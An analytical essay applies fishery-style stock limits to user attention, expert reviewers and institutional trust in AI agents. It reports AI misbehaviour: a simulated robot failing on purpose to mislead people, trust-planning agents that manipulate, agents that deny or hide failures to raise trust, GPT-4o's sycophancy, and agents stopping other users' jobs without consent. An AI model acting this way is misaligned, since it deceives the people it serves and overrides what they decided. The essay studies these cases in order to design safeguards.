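A notification volume budget caps the number of messages a service sends in a given period, either to each user or overall. The system scores each candidate message by its expected benefit and sends the highest-scoring ones until the budget runs out. The score of the last message sent acts like the Lagrange multiplier on the cost constraint in a CMDP, because the system sends no message that scores lower.

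An older Instagram model chose notifications that people were likely to click on, including many sent to people who would have opened the app anyway. Meta (2022) describes a newer model that estimates how much difference each notification makes and targets those with the largest effect. With this model, Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement.

A volume budget counts the messages sent and, like a fixed catch quota, does not shrink as users grow tired. It also treats all messages as equally draining. In the other half of their Facebook experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues kept the number of ads the same but replaced users' ads with ones meant for other people. In the long run, active time fell by 13 per cent, although the study's broader engagement index changed by only 0.03 standard deviations. If poorly chosen messages cause most of the depletion,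 an agent could stay within its budget and still use up its users' attention faster than before.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, has used a CMDP for its recommendations. In a method that its researchers published in 2023, the agent maximises how long people watch, while the expected totals of other responses, such as likes, follows and shares, have to stay above set levels. Training has two stages:

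1. For each of these other responses, the system learns a separate policy that tries to produce as much of it as possible.
2. It then trains the main policy to increase watch time while staying close to the policies from the first stage.

This is an actor-critic method, in which one part of the program, the actor, chooses videos and another, the critic, estimates the responses they will bring. The constraints stop the agent from gaining watch time with videos that nobody likes or shares. They set minimum levels for a flow of responses, which is closer to a minimum catch than to a minimum stock. The agent could keep meeting them for some time as its audience tired, if it chose videos that were better at provoking likes.

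None of these systems has a floor under users' remaining willingness to attend.

### A reference point for a notification agent

Such a floor would need the same parts as a biomass limit. The following example uses invented numbers for an agent that decides when to send optional notifications, not essential ones such as security alerts.

The indicator has to be independent of the agent, which would otherwise influence its own stock assessment. Each week, at the same hour, a separate team sends the same test message to a random sample of the agent's users and to a control group that the agent may never contact. Responsiveness is the sample's open rate divided by the control group's. If 6 per cent of the sample and 10 per cent of the control group open the message, responsiveness is 0.6. Holidays and news events affect both groups, so they largely cancel out, and the agent cannot improve the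 reading by choosing better moments to send its own messages. The idea of measuring both groups under identical conditions is borrowed from Google.

Suppose past data show that people whose responsiveness has fallen below 0.5 switch off notifications at several times the normal rate. Their decision is hard to reverse because the agent can no longer send them messages to win them back. The platform therefore sets the limit at 0.5.

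The buffer depends on the error in the indicator. With 2,000 test messages to each group, a responsiveness of 0.5 would mean about 100 opens among the agent's users and 200 in the control group. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is then

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1 - 0.05}{100} + \frac{1 - 0.10}{200}} = 0.12$$

Under the ICES formula, action starts at $0.5 \times \exp(1.645 \times 0.12) = 0.61$. With 20,000 messages to each group, it would start at only 0.53. But people can open a message and resent it, so sampling is not the only source of error. Suppose a survey asking users whether they welcome the notifications typically differs from the test-message results by 20 per cent. Adding that as an independent error raises $\sigma$ to 0.23 and the action point to 0.73. Ten times as many test messages would then lower the action point only to 0.70.

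The control rule allows no optional notifications when responsiveness is below 0.5 and up to 8 a week when it is above 0.73. Between those points, the limit rises linearly, so at a responsiveness of 0.6 the agent may send about 3.5 a week. If the logistic model is right, an agent that always sends the maximum settles at about 6.3 a week and a responsiveness of 0.68. It gets 43 opens per 100 users, compared with a possible 50.

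The permanent control group shows how rested people respond, but not how quickly tired people recover. To measure recovery, the platform has to stop sending optional notifications to a random selection of the agent's users and track their responsiveness. With the growth rate assumed here, it would rise from 0.60 to 0.62 in the first week, a gain of about a third of the sampling error in a single reading. After ten weeks it would reach 0.81, an increase the platform could easily detect.

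Large platforms already have many of the tools needed to measure long-term effects on users. Collis explains in *The consumer welfare effects of online ads* that companies such as Facebook run thousands of A/B tests every day and keep a holdout group out of all of them to measure their combined long-term effect. Facebook has shown no ads to 0.5 per cent of its users since 2013.

The length of the test matters more than its size. If notifications take as long as Pandora's ads to show their full effect, an engineer who mistakes the result of a month-long test for the final effect will estimate the drain on responsiveness at a third of its true value. The logistic model will then show opens peaking at 30 notifications a week, when the right number is 10 and sending more than 20 eventually drives responsiveness to zero.

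### What the indicator would miss

The limit of 0.5 in the example depends on a convenient fact about when people switch notifications off. For fish, serious harm usually means impaired recruitment. For attention, there is no agreement on what kind of harm counts as serious, or at what level. A platform might choose lost visits, while users might care more about lost sleep or concentration. Different measures can also give different results. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues gave people poorly matched ads, their use fell, but the payment they wanted for giving up Facebook for four weeks did not change.

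Users also differ in ways that a single limit for the average user ignores, and platforms already treat them differently. On Facebook, ads made up about 13 per cent of the main feed on average, and two-thirds of the daily variation in that share came from lasting differences between users. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think platforms show more ads to people who mind them less.

The average becomes more misleading when users leave. Suppose half the agent's users recover at a rate of 0.15 a week and half at 0.05, which averages to the 0.1 in the example. At 10 notifications a week, responsiveness settles at 0.67 in the first half and falls to zero in the second. The true average is 0.33, well below the limit. But if the second half switch off their notifications or delete the app, they drop out of the sample and the indicator rises to 0.67. The stock then looks healthy because the agent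 has driven away the users who had stopped responding.

The remedy is to keep counting everybody who was in each group at the start, with a response of zero for those who have left. By the end of Pandora's experiment, the group with the most ads had about 2 per cent fewer weekly listeners than the control group and listened for about 3 per cent fewer hours in total. Among people still listening, average listening time fell by only about 1 per cent, so a study limited to them would have missed most of the loss.

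People can also leave the study. In the Facebook experiment, more than three-quarters of participants remained after six weeks and more than half after nineteen. The groups lost people at similar rates, which is reassuring, but different kinds of people may still have left each group.

### Agents that ask for approval

An AI agent that asks a person to approve its actions draws on something more specific, the person's willingness to read each request before agreeing. None of the experiments above tested this willingness, so applying their results to it is an inference. If it does wear out, the loss is more serious than a missed visit, because the approval step is meant to catch the agent's mistakes.

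The approval rate is a poor indicator of this stock because it rises both when the agent proposes better actions and when the person stops reading. A better indicator is the share of faulty requests the person catches when somebody plants them among the real ones and makes sure that none can take effect.

But a single reviewer would provide little data. If the agent makes 100 requests a day and one in 50 is a planted fault, there would be 20 tests in ten working days. With a limit of an 80 per cent catch rate, the usual 5 per cent margin for error puts the action point at about 95 per cent, so the agent would have to cut its requests whenever the reviewer missed more than one fault in 20. Planting more faults would narrow the buffer but use up more of the attention that the buffer was meant to protect. Pooling several reviewers would provide more data but could hide one who had stopped reading.

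### The attention of expert reviewers

Scientific conferences and journals draw on a shared pool of attention from experts who read other people's papers, usually without pay. AI tools have made papers much quicker to write, and submissions have risen sharply.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limited each author to five submissions for its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the limit should keep the volume low enough for its committee of 99 to discuss papers properly. It gives "~800 submissions" for the 2025 and 2026 conferences, which almost certainly means 800 each, because the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027 after submissions to two similar conferences rose by 50 and 66 per cent. In early November 2026, STOC's public list contained 1,665 papers, about twice the earlier number and above the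 forecast range.

The final number may be lower because, under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper counts as withdrawn unless one of its authors had uploaded a talk of 20 to 30 minutes by 16 November. A human author has to give the talk, so the rule adds work that AI can't easily remove. The figures also don't show that the cap failed, since there might have been even more papers without it. One author near the top of the list appears on exactly five papers.

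A cap on papers per author is like a catch limit for each boat in a fishery that anyone may enter. It restrains the busiest boats, but the total catch can keep growing as more boats arrive. Such a cap can also be loose. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that a larger conference, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), received nearly 29,000 papers from 75,000 authors. If papers had three authors on average, a cap of five papers per author would have allowed 125,000.

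Jones (2026) reports in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?* that the preprint server arXiv has also begun to cap how many papers each person can submit. In *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, Cutts (2026) gives the limit as two a month. STOC requires authors to post every submission on arXiv, so anyone who personally posted five papers for the conference would now need to spread them over three months.

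Unlike fish left in the sea, an hour that a reviewer doesn't use this month doesn't add to the hours available next month. Willingness to review, however, could behave like a stock. Turner (2026), in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, describes reviewing 13 manuscripts for one journal in six months while turning down more requests than ever. That might be a sign of depletion, but a reviewer whose willingness had not changed would also refuse more often if more requests arrived.

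Organisers can also recruit more reviewers, at least for a time. AAAI's submissions roughly doubled in a year, but its reviewing committee tripled to 28,000, so papers per member fell from about 1.6 to 1.0. These figures do not show whether the new members reviewed as well as the old ones.

A rule to protect the reviewer pool would start from the number of papers it can handle. If each of STOC's 99 committee members could read 30 papers and each paper needed three readers, the conference could consider 990. With 1,665 submissions, it would have to turn away 675 or read them much more briefly, and it could announce in advance how it would choose them. The journal applied a less orderly version of this rule when it rejected Turner's manuscript without review, explaining that submissions had increased dramatically and that its reviewing capacity had not kept pace.

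## Institutional trust as a shared stock

People who are tired of notifications may become responsive again once the notifications stop, but donors whom a charity has misled may not, because a quiet month gives them no new reason to trust the charity. *Do You Trust the Process?* (Balepur, Pei and Sundaram, 2025) defines institutional trust as citizens' belief that institutions act as the public expects. This belief depends on how institutions behave, and it can cover a whole group of them, so one charity's agent may use up trust that other charities rely on.

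### Is trust lost faster than it is gained?

The best-known evidence comes from Slovic's *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993). Participants rated how much different news events about a nuclear power plant in their community would raise or lower their trust. Bad news had a much larger effect than good news. Slovic concluded that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, and called this the asymmetry principle.

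Later tests found that the effect depends on people's existing attitudes. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, found that people who already distrusted an industry trusted it less than others did after both good and bad news. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. People with firm views for or against it interpreted events to fit those views, but bad news still outweighed good news among the undecided.

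The asymmetry between losing and gaining trust also depends on the kind of information. White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, reanalysed Slovic's data and found less asymmetry for policies than for specific events. When they asked about the drug industry, good policies raised trust more than bad ones lowered it. Zhu, Yao and Jiang (2023), in *Vulnerability or resilience?*, had Chinese students play a money-sharing game with a partner who was secretly a computer. Unfair treatment lowered the students' willingness to rely on the partner by 1.3 points on a nine-point scale, while fair treatment raised it by 0.4. The difference was only borderline significant, and the asymmetry disappeared in a second experiment, where students learned about outcomes from a description.

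In a larger experiment, Liang showed news stories to 1,973 people in China (*Is Bad Always Stronger Than Good?*, 2026). A story about a restaurant manager who kept reusing old cooking oil lowered trust by 0.43 standard deviations. A story about a street seller who changed the oil daily raised it by 0.23. Liang measured trust in people generally, so the result may not apply to trust in institutions.

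Bad news therefore often counts for more than good news, perhaps about twice as much, but there are clear exceptions. Most of these studies record only a first reaction. *Crisis and Correction* (Zhu, Manion and Rothschild, 2025) examines the repair of trust after a real failure, a 2018 vaccine scandal in China. The scandal reduced trust in the government, and the government's later correction raised it again, except in cities that had been through a similar crisis and correction in 2016. Two cities with the same level of trust could thus recover differently, and a single number for the stock would not capture that difference.

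### Regrowth through conduct

A simple model shows what this does to the logistic curve. Let $T$ be trust, between 0 and 1. Each success closes a fraction $a$ of the gap to full trust, and each failure removes a fraction $b$ of the existing trust. If a share $f$ of dealings fail, trust settles where the average gain, $(1-f)a(1-T)$, equals the average loss, $fbT$:

$$T^* = \frac{(1-f)\,a}{(1-f)\,a + f\,b}$$

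If $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.10$, a failure at $T = 0.5$ lowers trust twice as much as a success raises it, which is close to the ratio in Liang's experiment. With these values, trust settles at 0.82 for an institution that fails 10 per cent of the time, at 0.67 for one that fails 20 per cent of the time, and at 0.54 for one that fails 30 per cent of the time. If $a$ and $b$ were equal, trust would settle at the success rate. The asymmetry makes people trust an institution less than its record deserves, but does not by itself make trust collapse.

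High trust takes the longest to repair. Trust needs 13 successes to return to its previous level after a failure at $T = 0.9$, but two after a failure at $T = 0.5$.

The bigger difference from a fish stock is that trust in this model doesn't grow while the institution does nothing. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) reports some evidence for this. In a simulated hospital, participants chose 60 times between sending a robot to deliver medicine by itself and driving it by hand. The researchers fitted a model in which trust is either high or low. Low trust had a 21 per cent chance of becoming high after the robot succeeded alone, and no chance when the participant drove it by hand. These percentages are rough because they come from only 16 people.

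People who distrust an institution may refuse to deal with it, and so never see its conduct improve. Suppose they accept each offer with probability $T$ and learn nothing from offers they refuse. Flawless service then raises trust by an average of $aT(1-T)$ per offer. This is the logistic curve again, with offers in place of years. Recovery from 0.1 to 0.5 takes roughly 45 offers, compared with 12 if everyone accepts.

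A rule that reduced all dealings as trust fell, the way fishery managers reduce the catch as a stock shrinks, would keep trust low. A better rule would stop the dealings most likely to fail or mislead and continue the safe ones.

### An agent whose community can refuse

Balepur and colleagues simulated an aid organisation that distributes something like solar panels or cooking stoves to 15 households in a social network. A reinforcement learning agent divides a fixed budget among the households by choosing the quality of service that each one gets. A household accepts with a probability equal to its trust, which then changes as follows:

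new trust = 0.5 × old trust + 0.5 × (0.8 × service received + 0.2 × fairness)

"Service received" is the average quality so far. Fairness is 1 minus the Gini index of inequality among the household and its neighbours. The process repeats for 25 rounds.

The agent's reward depends on the quality of service, the number of households served and the money left over. A weight $c$, from 0 to 1, sets how much the organisation cares about saving money. Trust does not appear in the reward, so it matters to the agent only because distrustful households refuse what it offers. The researchers compared three versions:

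- The **trust-unaware** agent knows only the social network.
- The **trust-aware** agent also knows each household's initial trust and how trust changes.
- The **learned-trust** agent knows how trust changes but not where it starts, and estimates each household's trust from whether it accepts or refuses.

When $c$ was 0.75 or more, both the trust-aware and trust-unaware agents earned high rewards by giving everyone little or nothing, and trust fell. The two agents differed most clearly at $c = 0.5$. When initial trust averaged less than about two-thirds, the trust-aware agent earned more for the organisation than the trust-unaware one, but fairness and trust did not improve. Balepur and colleagues suspect that the trust-aware agent stopped serving households likely to refuse. With higher initial trust, fairness and trust improved, but the organisation's reward fell.

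The learned-trust agent usually produced more fairness and trust than the trust-unaware one, but again left the organisation worse off. The researchers attribute this to its estimates, which avoided extremes and so kept it from concentrating the service on one or two households. It therefore treated people better than an agent that knew more about their trust.

They also tried a quota, which cut the trust-aware agent's reward whenever it served fewer than half the households. At $c = 0.25$, the quota helped both the organisation and the community. At $c = 0.5$, it raised fairness and trust but reduced the organisation's reward. At higher values of $c$, the agent responded by serving a few more households very unevenly, which lowered fairness and trust.

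These results rest on simulated communities, five runs per setting and coefficients that the researchers chose. The settings also leave trust little room to vary. A budget of 1 divided among 15 households gives an average service quality of at most 0.067, so average trust cannot settle above $0.8 \times 0.067 + 0.2 = 0.25$, whatever the agent does. Giving every household the same tiny amount would still produce trust of about 0.20. The update rule also lets trust rise as fast as it falls, so the simulation does not test Slovic's asymmetry.

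Isolated households kept relatively high trust in the simulation because they had no neighbours to compare themselves with. An organisation in this model could raise trust by preventing neighbours from comparing their services, without improving anyone's service.

### Robots that plan around a person's trust

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) treats a person's trust in a robot as a hidden state in a partially observed Markov decision process. The robot clears bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table, and the person can step in and move any object instead. The robot infers trust from whether the person steps in.

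Their robot moved the bottles first, because dropping one would do no harm, and left the glass until people trusted it more. In an online experiment with 201 participants, people stepped in to move the glass 31 per cent less often than with a robot that ignored trust and went for the glass first. This plan resembles the rule suggested above because it starts with safe actions when trust is low.

The researchers then simulated a robot that would drop the glass nine times out of ten. Its best plan was to fail with the bottles on purpose if the person seemed too trusting, so that the person would step in before the robot reached the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan scored −1.36 on average, compared with −1.65 for a plan that maximised trust. A biomass limit only has to stop a stock from getting too small, but trust can also be too high, because people who trust an unreliable agent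 stop checking its work.

Deliberate failure is a troubling way to correct that, since it works by misleading the person about what the robot can do. *ToP-ToM* (2023) describes related work in which robots that planned around trust turned to manipulative behaviour. One model in that work assumes that people do the opposite of what a distrusted robot advises, so such a robot could get people to take an action by advising against it.

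*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) examines the conflict between influence and trust for a self-driving car that repeatedly merges in front of the same driver. If the driver learns that the car always gives way, the driver stops letting it in. Earlier controllers kept their influence by being unpredictable, which reduced trust. The new controller minimises a weighted sum of penalties for losing influence and losing trust, while meeting a strict requirement on driving performance. In a user study, people trusted it more than controllers designed only for influence, and it performed about as well. It may still trade trust for influence, whereas a limit reference point would set a minimum level of trust.

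### Trust that an agent has not earned

Requiring trust to stay above a minimum level could reward deception. A skipper's words don't change the size of a fish stock, but an agent that talks to people can raise their trust by flattering them or hiding its failures. An independent survey would not solve the problem, because people really would trust the agent more.

Suppose the lower limit on trust in the simple model is 0.6. An agent that fails 30 per cent of the time leaves trust at 0.54, below the limit. Trust settles at 0.74 if the agent halves its failures, or if it hides half of them and people count those as successes. Hiding them may well take less effort.

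The hospital experiment shows how a planner might discover this. After a failed delivery, the robot explained briefly, explained at length, apologised and made a promise, or denied making a mistake. The table gives Mangalindan and colleagues' estimates of what happened to trust after each response. The last column shows how often trust would be high in the long run, calculated from these estimates for simple deliveries and a robot that succeeds 75 per cent of the time.

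| Response to a failure | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high | Share of trials with high trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 88% | 0% | 73% |
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% | 65% |
| Long explanation | 74% | 10% | 59% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% | 51% |

An agent rewarded for high trust would choose denial over any other single response. It could do slightly better, at 76 per cent, by denying its mistakes to people who trust it and giving long explanations to those who don't. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot is at fault, but nothing in their trust measure would stop an agent from denying fault anyway.

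A commercial example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, which made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

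OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and people in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no pre-release test tracked sycophancy, and the company went ahead. It began withdrawing the update four days after the release started.

A thumbs-up records approval of an answer, not trust in an institution, and OpenAI does not report whether trust rose. The case does show that rewarding approval can contribute to flattery, and that a trial measuring approval may then fail to detect it.

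### Limits on conduct and the motive to manipulate

A designer can instead put the limit on trustworthiness, meaning what the agent does. In the simple model, trust stays at or above 0.6 as long as no more than 25 per cent of dealings fail. Auditors could enforce that 25 per cent limit directly by checking a sample of the agent's work. Flattery would not help the agent pass. The limit would work like a limit on the fishing rate rather than on biomass.

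But trust can also fall for reasons the audit doesn't cover, such as unfairness between neighbours. A trust survey is still useful as an alarm, provided that a low score triggers an investigation and the agent gets no reward for a high one.

Audits also have to catch enough of what an agent hides. Suppose exposure of a hidden failure destroys half of existing trust, while an admitted failure removes the usual 10 per cent. At $T = 0.6$, hiding a failure raises expected trust unless auditors expose at least a quarter of hidden failures. The deterrent would also be weaker if the agent's planning horizon were too short to include the loss of trust on exposure. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and let expert judgement block a release even when trial results look good. These are internal checks, so the company that gains from users' approval still decides what counts as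 a failure.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the agent's reason to manipulate people at all. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. Users' political beliefs are one of their examples, and trust plausibly qualifies. Their method scores an action as follows:

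1. Separate the delicate part of the world from the rest.
2. Choose a default action, such as sending a standard message.
3. Predict how the delicate part would develop after the default action.
4. Score the candidate action as if the delicate part had developed in that way.

Under the path-specific objective, the agent gains nothing from changing the delicate part, though it may still change it by accident. Suppose a charity's agent could publish a falsely reassuring report that costs £10,000 and raises trust, which brings in £40,000 of later donations. An ordinary far-sighted agent would publish it for a net gain of £30,000. An agent with the path-specific objective would count only the cost, so it would not publish.

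The same objective also removes the agent's reason to preserve trust. Suppose an honest appeal raises £100,000, while an alarming one raises £120,000 but costs £50,000 in later donations because donors trust the charity less. The ordinary agent prefers the honest appeal because it raises £100,000 overall, compared with £70,000 for the alarming one. The path-specific agent ignores the later loss and sends the alarming appeal. A fishing agent that treated the fish stock as delicate would do even worse. It would score each catch as if the stock had followed its default path, so it would have no reason to leave any fish for later.

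Farquhar and colleagues recognise that their method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They describe proving stability as an open challenge. If Slovic is right, trust is often not stable, since ordinary failures can damage it unintentionally. The method would therefore need a separate limit on conduct. It also needs a good model of how trust develops, because experiments alone cannot identify effects on trust beyond a single step.

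### When every agent stays within its limit

So far we have treated trust in each agent as a separate stock, but trust often spreads across several agents, as it did among the hospital robots. Although participants met a differently named robot in each trial, the fitted model has a single level of trust that carries over from each robot to the next.

In a shared fishery, separate limits can fail even when everyone obeys them. For the example stock, a fishing rate of 0.1 is half the rate that gives maximum sustainable yield, so it is cautious for a fleet fishing alone. Two fleets each fishing at that rate hold the stock at 50 thousand tonnes, and three hold it at 25 thousand. With four, the total rate equals the stock's growth rate of 0.4, and the stock declines to zero.

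Trust can decline in the same way if failures become public and successes do not. Suppose each of several agents completes one task a week and fails 5 per cent of the time. Each person deals with one agent but hears about every agent's failures. In the simple model, trust settles at 0.90 with one agent, about 0.66 with five and about 0.49 with ten. A single agent could fail 25 per cent of the time without breaching a limit of 0.6, but ten agents that each fail 5 per cent of the time breach it.

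If people heard about successes as often as failures, the number of agents would not affect the level at which trust settles. A designer would therefore need to find out how news of both spreads before deciding whether separate limits are enough.

### Language models that share a resource

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation platform that tests whether groups of language models can manage a shared resource, such as a fishery. Only the largest and most powerful models sustained the resource, and even the best did so in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Communication between the agents was key to sustaining it.

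*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* describes a standard set-up of five copies of the same model, and a prompt telling each agent that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a given amount. The prompt gives the agents both a safe total and an equal share of it, but doesn't enforce either. Without the prompt, an agent that plans only for itself would have to work out both numbers and guess whether the others had done the same.

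Newer studies have varied the institutions around the agents. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) examines self-government in GovSim and cites work on elected leaders, sanctions and reputation.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied tasks closer to real office work in *Worse Together*. They compared a coordinator, one agent that serves all the users, with teams in which each user has a separate agent. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for running AI models that was too small for all their jobs. The table gives the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible.

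| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | 64 | 32 |
| Separate agents that can send messages | 30 | 12 |
| Separate agents that cannot | 7 | 2 |

The main problem was inaction in larger teams rather than a rush to grab the budget. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen, and for GPT-5.6-sol it fell from 82 to 25 per cent. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did.

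Adding a team leader with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams at every size. When the researchers told the leader to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. In another setting, four agents competed to get software changes approved before a deadline. Opus 5 teams achieved 81 per cent of the best possible value, and 97 per cent when they had a priority order fixed in advance and a leader that dropped the last item. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a leader.

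A computing budget does not regrow, so these experiments test how agents divide it, not whether they sustain a stock. They are still relevant to shared limits, because a group can stay within its budget and waste most of it.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows that spare capacity can also go to waste when every agent is told about it but nobody says which agent should use it. Nine identical agents had to choose between two services without seeing one another's choices. With the right split they would have completed eight jobs, but if they all responded to the same good news by choosing the same service, the other stood idle. If the agents had known both capacities, they could each have chosen at random, with odds that left no agent able to gain by choosing differently. Each would then have picked the first service 81 per cent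 of the time, and together they would have completed about 7.3 jobs on average.

### Dividing a total into shares

Fisheries can handle both problems by setting a total allowable catch and dividing it into shares. In the example fishery, Canada's default rule allows 10 thousand tonnes when the stock is at 50, so each of five equal fleets may take 2 thousand. If the stock falls to 30, the total drops to 3 thousand tonnes and each fleet's share to 600 tonnes. If a sixth fleet joins, the total stays the same, and the new fleet must get its share from the existing five.

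Other arrangements protect less:

| Arrangement for the example stock | Stock falls from 50 to 30 | Five more fleets join the original five |
|---|---|---|
| Each fleet may take 2 thousand tonnes | Catch stays at 10 and exceeds growth | Catch doubles to 20 |
| Each fleet may take 4% of the stock | Catch falls to 6 | Total rate reaches 0.4 and the stock dwindles to nothing |
| One total, no shares | Catch falls to 3 | Total holds, but fleets race for it |
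| One total, divided into shares | Catch falls to 3 | Total holds and each share shrinks |

The race in the third row arises because others may use up the total while a fleet waits. Shares remove that reason to hurry, but someone has to decide who gets them. Equal shares can also leave part of the total with a fleet that has little use for it, unless fleets are allowed to trade.

The same arithmetic gives a limit on the agents' combined failures. With ten agents in the public-failure example, trust stays at 0.6 if each fails no more than about 3.2 per cent of the time. With twenty, the limit for each is about 1.6 per cent. A buffer for uncertainty would lower both limits.

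Such shares make sense for honest mistakes, or for activities like fundraising appeals that risk annoying people. But deception should be banned however healthy the stock of trust looks, because a share would amount to permission to deceive a certain number of people.

Shares also depend on knowing how much each party took. A port inspector can weigh each boat's catch, but if trust in charities falls after a month of misleading appeals, it is hard to tell from a survey how much of the loss each charity caused. Auditors could instead count each agent's failures if they had access to every agent that affects the same public. A company can give them access to its own agents, but when the agents belong to competing companies, an outside body would have to set the total and be able to stop any agent that had used up its share.
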